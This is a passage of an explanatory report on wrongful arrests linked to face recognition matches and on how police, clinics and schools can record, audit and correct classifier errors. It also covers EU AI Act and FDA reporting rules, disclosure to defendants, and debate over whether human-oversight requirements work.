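According to the lawsuit, the police in neighboring West Fargo decided the face recognition results were not enough to support charges. The Fargo department allegedly had no policy, training or oversight for face recognition at the time. If both allegations are true, what happened to Lipps depended on which department handled the result.

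### Alain Vizcay Osorio: what the judge decided

A written policy may not be enough to prevent wrongful arrests. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent check. According to his complaint, officers were already allowed to use face recognition only for leads, and could not identify a suspect from it alone. He alleges that Detective Ryan Kilmer relied on a face recognition match without adequately verifying the suspect's identity.

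ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) dates the arrest to 2024, although reports disagree about the year. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the check. As in the Lipps case, the defense supplied the evidence of the suspect's whereabouts that cleared him.

On November 6, 2026, US District Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have gotten a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

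Kilmer denies wrongdoing. He claimed qualified immunity, which usually protects officials from lawsuits for damages unless they violated clearly established law, and argued that Osorio had not shown such a violation. Meredith rejected that defense at this stage.

The ruling is important but narrower than some headlines suggest. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Meredith has not found that Kilmer relied only on the match. Kilmer can still contest that claim with evidence. Other courts may find the reasoning persuasive, but a district judge's decision does not bind them.

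### Evidence that repeats the software's mistake

Police may believe they have corroborated a face recognition match when they have only tested the same resemblance again. A face search returns people who look like the suspect, so if it returns an innocent person, a witness may pick that person from a lineup because of the same resemblance.

Suppose that police think there is a 50% chance that their suspect is guilty. Witnesses in such cases pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an innocent suspect, chosen for unrelated reasons, 10% of the time. If a witness picks the suspect, the chance of guilt rises to 86%:

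$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.86$$

If the innocent suspects are lookalikes from a face search, witnesses might pick them 40% of the time. The same choice by a witness would then raise the chance of guilt to only 60%. These figures are invented, but witnesses in an experiment described earlier chose the wrong person more often when the face came from a larger gallery.

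Robert Dillon's lawsuit in Florida involves this problem. Police in Jacksonville Beach accused him of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026), which calls him Richard, reports that he told them he had been more than 300 miles away. Police obtained a warrant using a face match and a statement from a restaurant employee who had picked his photograph from a lineup. He was later cleared.

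The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* argues that the lineup was unreliable because it placed a lookalike among random filler photographs. The ACLU, which is bringing the suit, also describes evidence that police allegedly left out of the warrant application. An employee had called the suspect a "regular" at the restaurant, but Dillon lived five hours away. A search of license plate readers had found no sign of his car near the restaurant around the time of the crime.

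*A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* (Torpey, 2026) reports a further allegation from late November 2026. Dillon's lawyers claim that other face recognition searches produced contradictory results, and that police did not show the judge those results either. A judge who saw only the 93% match could easily have read it as a 93% chance of guilt.

Williams, Lipps, Osorio and Dillon all claim that police left out important information when seeking an arrest. A judge is supposed to be an independent check, but usually depends on the police for the facts. A judge's approval of a warrant therefore adds little assurance that a match is right if the officer's application omits the evidence against the match.

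### What should count as corroboration

A useful corroboration rule has to specify what kind of evidence counts. Evidence adds little if an innocent lookalike would probably pass the same test.

| Evidence | Would it help rule out a lookalike? |
|---|---|
| An analyst compares the candidate with the probe image | Only if the image shows enough detail to tell similar people apart |
| A witness picks the candidate from a lineup | Weakly, because the software chose the candidate for looking like the suspect |
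| A second face search uses the same image | Partly, and a conflicting result is a reason for doubt |
| Phone, bank or travel records show where the candidate was | Yes, if the records show that the candidate was the one using the phone or card |
| Police find the stolen goods or matching fingerprints | Yes |

Police should also look for evidence that the candidate is innocent, since such evidence cleared Lipps and Osorio. When they apply for a warrant, they should state which image they searched with, its quality, the candidate's rank and score, and any searches that gave a different result. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

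Rules that require corroboration will prevent some correct matches from ever leading to an arrest, because a blurry video may be the only other evidence of a crime. Police can still follow up on these matches by checking records or interviewing the person. Researchers have not yet measured how many wrongful arrests these rules prevent or how many guilty people avoid arrest because of them.

### What a few known cases cannot show

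Counts of known wrongful arrests vary by source and date. In 2025, Merino and colleagues counted at least seven. By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine, and in June 2026 CBS News reported more than a dozen. Yu and Wessler, in *more than a dozen wrongful arrests*, describe Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma arrested on a warrant from Maryland, as the fourteenth.

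These counts can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many arrests have followed face searches across the country or how many wrongful ones haven't become public. Suppose there have been 5,000 such arrests. If the 14 known wrongful arrests are the only ones, the error rate is about 0.3%. But if only one wrongful arrest in 50 becomes public, there have been 700, and the rate is 14%.

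Many wrongful arrests probably stay hidden. A defendant may never learn that police used face recognition, particularly if the warrant application doesn't mention it. Someone without a strong alibi or a good lawyer may have trouble proving that the match was wrong, and some innocent people plead guilty to get out of jail sooner. The cases that become public are therefore more likely to involve people who, like Lipps, had records placing them far from the crime.

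However, lawsuits don't cover the searches that helped police find the right person or cleared someone a witness had wrongly accused. They also can't show whether face recognition causes more wrongful arrests than the methods police would otherwise use, such as eyewitness identification, which led to serious mistakes long before this software existed.

Baltimore County has slightly better numbers for gun alerts. Its staff received thousands of them between 2023 and 2025, and the armed stop at Kenwood is the only such stop to become widely known. This suggests the school system's reviewers usually kept false alarms from leading to armed stops. It doesn't show how often a canceled alert nearly led to one, for instance because a principal noticed the cancellation just before calling the police.

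## Recording, reporting and correcting errors

Police forces, clinics and schools often don't know how often their classifiers are wrong, because they check only some of the labels and keep poor records of the rest. They could learn much more by recording a few facts about each case and rechecking a random sample of the cases the software didn't flag. The law doesn't yet require many of them to do this. Europe's main rules start to apply in December 2027, and US federal error-reporting rules cover medical devices but not face searches or gun detectors.

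### Why organizations don't know their error rates

Suppose a clinic's software labels 200 images "refer" and 10,000 "do not refer". Reviewers check the 200 "refer" images and confirm 150, so the clinic reports that 75% of the software's "refer" labels are right.

The clinic's records don't show how many cases the software missed, because nobody checked the 10,000 patients it labeled negative. The software found 150 cases, which would be 94% of the total if it missed 10 and only 60% if it missed 100.

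The 150 confirmations are uncertain too, because the reviewers saw the label before they judged the image. If they wrongly accepted 30 false referrals, only 120 of the 200 labels were right, or 60%. Later eye examinations could reveal such errors, but only if someone sends the results back and matches them to the labels. Police have the same difficulty, because the analyst who ran a face search may never hear that prosecutors dropped the case.

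Many organizations also don't record how many images the software processed. A school with 100 false alarms has a false positive rate of 0.1% if its cameras recorded 100,000 harmless objects, and 1% if they recorded 10,000. Without the total, staff can't tell whether a rise in false alarms comes from worse software or from more cameras.

Simple counts can expose serious errors. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the Federation of American Scientists, false matches led staff to confront customers and search an 11-year-old girl. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Rite Aid had no procedure for tracking false matches. In one five-day period, the software sent more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, all for the same person on the watchlist. Nobody could have visited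 that many stores in that time, so a daily count of alerts per person would have revealed the problem.

### What a useful record contains

| What to record | What it allows people to do |
|---|---|
| The original image, and any enlarged or restored version | Recheck the label against what the camera recorded |
| Image quality, such as blur, brightness and face size | Calculate error rates for poor images |
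| Score, threshold and software version | Find other labels that the same fault may have affected |
| The label and everything else on the reviewer's screen | Check whether the display misled the reviewer |
| The reviewer's name and decision, and whether they judged the image before seeing the label | Measure how many wrong labels reviewers correct and how many right ones they overturn |
| The later outcome, and how someone established it | Count the errors |
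| Any correction, and everyone who received the label | Send the correction to each of them |

For a face search, the record should also include the gallery, the full candidate list and any other searches for the same person.

*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on Futurium, a forum that the European Commission hosts, suggests a good test of such records. If a clinician overrode a high-confidence recommendation six months ago, the organization should still be able to show what the clinician saw, including the score and the model version. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* similarly warns that an organizational chart doesn't prove that anyone oversees a system. An organization needs to be able to name the reviewer and show what authority that person had.

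The form should let people enter "unknown" as an outcome. Suppose a police force follows up 200 face matches and learns that 60 were right and 20 were wrong, but never finds out about the other 120. If it counts those 120 as right, its error rate is 10%. If it leaves them out, the rate is 25%. The true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 70%, so the force should publish all three counts.

Keeping a full record of every image would be expensive and intrude on the privacy of many people who have done nothing wrong. A school could instead count every object the software examines, keep a full record of each alert, and save a random sample of the rest for a limited time. Live facial recognition is harder to audit this way, because British police delete the face data of people who don't match the watchlist. Police can put volunteers on a test watchlist and count how many the cameras miss, as British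 testers have done.

### Estimating missed cases

An organization can estimate how many cases its software misses by auditing a random sample of its negative labels:

1. Draw the sample at random from all negative labels in a given period, such as 300 of the clinic's 10,000.
2. Mix in some positive cases and hide the labels and scores, so that the auditors can't guess the software's answer.
3. Ask qualified people to judge each case, using better evidence than the original image if possible, such as a full eye examination.
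4. Count the misses, and calculate a range for the true rate as well as a single estimate.

The range matters most when the auditors find nothing. If a share *p* of all negative labels is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

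For 300 cases with no errors, the upper limit is about 1%. The clinic's 10,000 negative labels could therefore still include about 100 missed patients. The table shows what this means for sensitivity if the software correctly referred 120 patients:

| Negative labels checked, with no errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Possible misses among 10,000 | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
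| 100 | 3% | 300 | 29% |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 80% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 92% |

An audit of 300 cases could therefore find no misses even if the software misses almost half of all patients with the disease. The audit is still worth doing because it would probably reveal a very high error rate. If the auditors found 3 misses in 300, the best estimate would be 100 misses among the 10,000, with a plausible range of roughly 20 to 290.

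Auditors can find more errors with the same effort by checking more of the cases that are likely to be wrong, such as poor images and scores just below the threshold. They then have to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 negative labels come from poor images, and the auditors check 150 of those and 150 of the other 9,000. They find 6 misses among the poor images and none among the others. The weighted estimate is 4% of 1,000, or 40 misses. Applying the overall rate of 6 in 300 to all 10,000 labels would give 200 misses, five times the weighted estimate. Up to about 180 misses could also remain among the other 9,000, since finding none in 150 only rules out rates above about 2%.

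Random sampling is unlikely to find the guns a detector misses. In the earlier example of 100,000 objects, the detector missed one gun, and a sample of 300 negative labels would almost certainly not include it. A school instead has to test the detector with replica guns at different distances and at night. If the detector finds all 60 replicas in such a test, it could still be missing up to 5% of guns under those conditions.

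Auditors make mistakes too. If they recognize only 80% of the classifier's misses, the true number is about a quarter higher than their count. They may recognize far fewer on blurred images, so an audit that relies on the same image as the classifier may find few errors because the auditors can't see them.

### Error reports by image quality, site and group

A single error rate can hide the conditions in which a classifier fails. This invented report covers 500 people who had a disease:

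| Images | People with the disease | Missed | Miss rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 37 | 7% | 5% to 10% |
| Sharp | 400 | 12 | 3% | 2% to 5% |
| Poor | 100 | 25 | 25% | 17% to 35% |
| Poor, from one small clinic | 20 | 1 | 5% | 0.1% to 25% |

The clinic in the last row seems to do much better than the others with poor images, but it has too few cases to be sure. A report that gave only the percentages would make it look like an example for the others to follow.

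Comparing sites can also reveal unequal treatment. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Rite Aid's false positive rates were higher in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities. To find the cause, investigators should compare groups at the same site and with similar images. If Black customers have more false matches only in stores with old cameras, new cameras might solve much of the problem, but if the difference persists with good images, the company needs to change the software or its threshold.

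Schools may have reasons to withhold some information, since a list of cameras that fail to detect guns would help someone planning an attack. Maryland law has a broader restriction. In its *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025), the Maryland Center for School Safety explains that its published reports must leave out information about individual schools and school systems. By October 2025, four of the state's 24 school systems were using AI to look for weapons in camera footage, and six were considering it. The center warns that a human needs to verify every alert from a weapon detection system. Parents could better judge the burden these alerts create if the state published combined counts of alerts, false alarms and police responses, which would not expose any one school.

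### Checking for changes

A new camera changes the images, and a software update may change what a score means. After either change, an organization should test the new setup before relying on it and keep error counts from before and after the change separate.

The least expensive way to test an update is to run the old and new versions on the same saved images. Suppose they give different labels to 30 of 1,000 images. If there are only two possible labels, exactly one version is right on each of those 30, so people need to check only those images to find out which version makes fewer errors. If the new version is right on 20 and the old one on 10, the new version makes 10 fewer errors on the 1,000 images, although a difference this small could be due to chance. This test can't find errors that both versions make.

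Between updates, staff can watch for changes in the number of alerts, the spread of scores, the share of rejected images and how often reviewers disagree with the software, all without knowing the right answers. If a school usually gets 20 alerts a week, chance alone would rarely produce fewer than 7 or more than 33, so a week outside that range is a reason to check the cameras. Staff are likely to investigate a sudden rise because it makes work for them, but a fall may be more dangerous, since a dirty lens can stop the software from detecting anything.

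### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including software that identifies people at a distance by their faces, and many medical devices. Weapon detectors are not on the list of high-risk uses, so a school's gun detector may not have to meet these requirements.

Most of them do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had come out, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

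| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | The article on reporting serious incidents began to apply |
| September 2, 2027 | Deadline for official guidance on plans for monitoring systems in use |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules start for listed uses, including remote face recognition |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
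| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Systems that reach the market before the high-risk rules start, other than those meant for public authorities, are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Vendors can keep selling new copies of an exempt system. This spares buyers from replacing working equipment but gives vendors a reason to delay major improvements.

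The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output and override them. Companies must also help reviewers stay aware of automation bias. *Article 26* requires organizations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A separate duty to promote staff knowledge of AI already applies, but the 2026 amendments weakened it. Organizations must now support their staff's learning but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

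Under the EU AI Act, nobody may act on an identification from a remote biometric system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if they consider this requirement disproportionate, so it may not apply where a wrong match can lead to an arrest. An explanatory passage of the Act, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also allows one of the two to be the system's operator. The rule does not require them to judge the faces before seeing the software's score, and if both see it first, they may accept the same lookalike.

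**Declared accuracy.** Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy, but it requires a system's instructions for use to state how accurate the system is and how the company measured this. The instructions must also describe foreseeable conditions that affect accuracy.

**Logging.** High-risk systems must record events automatically, and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is short for a criminal case. In the Williams case, more than a year passed between the theft and the arrest. For remote face recognition, Article 12 requires logs to record at least the database searched, the people who verified the result and the images that led to a match. The logs need not include images that led to no match, which an auditor would need in order to find misses.

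Police who search recorded images must also document each search in the police file and send regulators annual reports, though both can leave out sensitive operational details. They may not rely solely on the software's output to make a decision that harms someone legally. They usually need authorization from a judge or similar authority within 48 hours, but not to initially identify a suspect from facts directly linked to a crime. That exception would cover many searches like the one that led to Williams.

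**Serious incidents.** The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a company to report a serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or a violation of fundamental rights, to the authorities within 15 days of learning about it. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread violation. An organization that uses the system must tell the company about an incident immediately. For medical devices, the article covers only violations of fundamental rights, because companies report harm to patients under separate device rules.

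It is unclear how much of the incident article has any effect yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026 as its starting date, but the rules that define high-risk systems start later. A company could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until those rules start. The Commission published draft guidance in September 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* noted in summer 2026 that the final version had still not been published.

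A legal change already in effect allows companies and users, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias when no other data would do. This removes a legal obstacle to reporting errors by group, but it does not require organizations that only use a system to produce such reports.

### Medical-device reports in the United States

US manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to contribute to a death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals have 10 working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Doctors' offices have no such duty, although retinal screening increasingly takes place there and the images are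 often worse than those taken in eye clinics.

In *More than Algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021 about devices that use machine learning. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events. Most reports described problems with the device, and only 7% described problems with how people used it. Problems with use were about four times as likely to involve actual harm, but people may be more likely to report a mistake in use when it has hurt someone. The findings fit the evidence that poor images and human decisions both matter.

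Other researchers found that many reports contain too little information to be useful. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues reviewed 429 reports about devices that included AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to the reported problem in 108 (25%) and could not tell in another 148 (34%). In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, nearly all of them about a few products.

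A small number of reports doesn't show that a product is safe. A doctor can easily notice that a scanner has stopped working, but when software misses a tiny bleed in the retina, the patient may go blind years later without anyone checking the software's original label. The reports also don't include the number of patients screened, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them. They are more useful for finding new kinds of failure than for estimating how common those failures are.

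### Telling defendants about face searches

A defendant can't challenge a face recognition search without knowing that it took place. A 2024 Washington Post investigation of records from police in 15 states, covering more than 1,000 criminal cases, found that police seldom disclosed these searches. A search can affect later evidence. If the software found a lookalike and a witness then picked that person from a lineup because of the resemblance, the search affects how much weight the identification deserves. Some departments reason, however, that a match is only a lead and that the evidence in court is whatever the police found afterward.

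Under the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland*, US prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favors the defendant. Courts have disagreed about how this rule applies to face searches. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who had not received the photographs of the search's other possible matches. The court reasoned that he had not shown the photographs would have changed the outcome, although this is hard to show without seeing them.

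A New Jersey appeals court took a different view in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). After an armed robbery, a state intelligence center searched for a match to an image from surveillance video and found none. Detectives then sent the footage to the New York Police Department, where an analyst made a new still and named Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses later picked him from photo lineups.

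The court ordered prosecutors to disclose information Arteaga had requested about the search, including the software's error rates, the original and edited images, the other candidates and the analyst's qualifications. Lucy Family Institute's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* calls Arteaga's case a landmark that required disclosure of the AI's design. The details of the individual search may be more useful to most defendants than the design, because a lawyer can show a jury that an analyst edited an image or that an earlier search found nobody, but needs an expert to explain a neural network.

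The decision binds trial courts only in New Jersey. Since October 2024, a Maryland statute has required prosecutors to tell defendants which face recognition systems police used and which results led to further investigation. Such rules work only if police keep the candidate list and the image they searched with. Disclosure also comes too late for someone who has spent months in jail before receiving the evidence.

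### What a wrongly labeled person needs

People need to know that a classifier labeled them, what the label was and who acted on it. Police may need to delay telling a suspect during an investigation, but they have much less reason to once they have arrested someone. European rules will require organizations to tell people when a listed high-risk system helps make decisions about them, with separate rules for police that allow delays. Patients whom a classifier wrongly labeled "do not refer" need notice most urgently, because they believe they are healthy. A clinic that discovers one software version missed disease in blurred images can call back the right patients only if it recorded the version and the image quality.

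A person labelled by a classifier should be able to contest the label by seeing the original image and submitting evidence, such as bank records or a second medical opinion. Someone who did not make the first decision should review the case by a fixed deadline. Without such a process, errors can take a long time to correct. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault after software matched him to a grainy picture of a partly covered face. He spent 17 months in jail, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that it took him two years to clear his name.

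The AI Act will give people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in some decisions that seriously affect them. An explanation does not by itself change the decision, so people also need someone with the power to reverse it.

A label can spread to text messages, screenshots, police files, patient records and other agencies' databases, so every system that receives it should also receive any correction, and someone should confirm that the correction arrived. At Kenwood High School, the alert was cancelled within two minutes, but the officers did not find out in time. European data protection law already requires organizations to correct inaccurate personal data and usually to inform everyone who received it.

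A wrongful arrest can also make future errors more likely. Police photograph the person and may add the picture to the gallery used for later face searches. Unless police remove it, an innocent person who resembles one criminal could keep appearing on candidate lists for other crimes.

Correcting an error can conflict with keeping a record of it. A person who was wrongly labelled may reasonably want every trace of the label deleted, while an auditor needs to know that the software made a mistake. An agency can usually satisfy both by deleting the person's name and face image and keeping the score, image quality, software version and outcome.

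Regulators can require companies to do much of this. The Federal Trade Commission's order against Rite Aid banned the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years. If Rite Aid uses a similar system later, it must notify customers when it adds them to a database or acts against them because of a match, and it must investigate their complaints. The order also required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and to tell other companies that had received them to do the same.

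### Do oversight rules make flawed systems acceptable?

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, examined 41 policies requiring human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argues that such policies can do harm. The policies are based on the assumption that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but he finds that the evidence mostly contradicts this. They give agencies a false sense of security, because a system that looks too unreliable to use by itself seems acceptable with a person in charge. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

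Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and decide whether to approve it.

The face-matching experiments described earlier give his argument considerable support, and the Federation of American Scientists also warns that a human check is not enough. The Act's two-person rule would not help much if neither person could see the face clearly.

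Laws seldom rely on human oversight alone, which partly answers Green. The AI Act also requires accuracy figures, logs and incident reports, and people interviewed for IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* stressed that oversight was never meant to cover every risk. But the Act does not require an organization to measure how many wrong labels its reviewers catch, so an agency could meet the oversight rule with reviewers who catch hardly any.

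The current text of Article 14 explicitly mentions automation bias. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore goes too far in claiming that the article does not acknowledge how hard it is to supervise a system that people trust because it is usually accurate. However, knowing about the bias does not help a person identify a blurred face.

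Other researchers think oversight can work under the right conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) argues that the overseer needs enough power over the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. A guard who cannot cancel a police response lacks the power, and an analyst given a 10-pixel image of a face lacks the information. An agency can use these conditions to find weak points in its oversight, but it would still have to test whether its reviewers make better decisions.

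Green's criticism applies strongly to police forces and schools that have never tested their reviewers, but less to breast screening, where large trials have measured how radiologists and software perform together. Under his remedy, a long approval process could delay a system that would prevent blindness or find a missing child. An agency could reduce the delay by running the system for a few months without acting on its labels, then publishing the error rates of both the software and the reviewers before it asks for approval.
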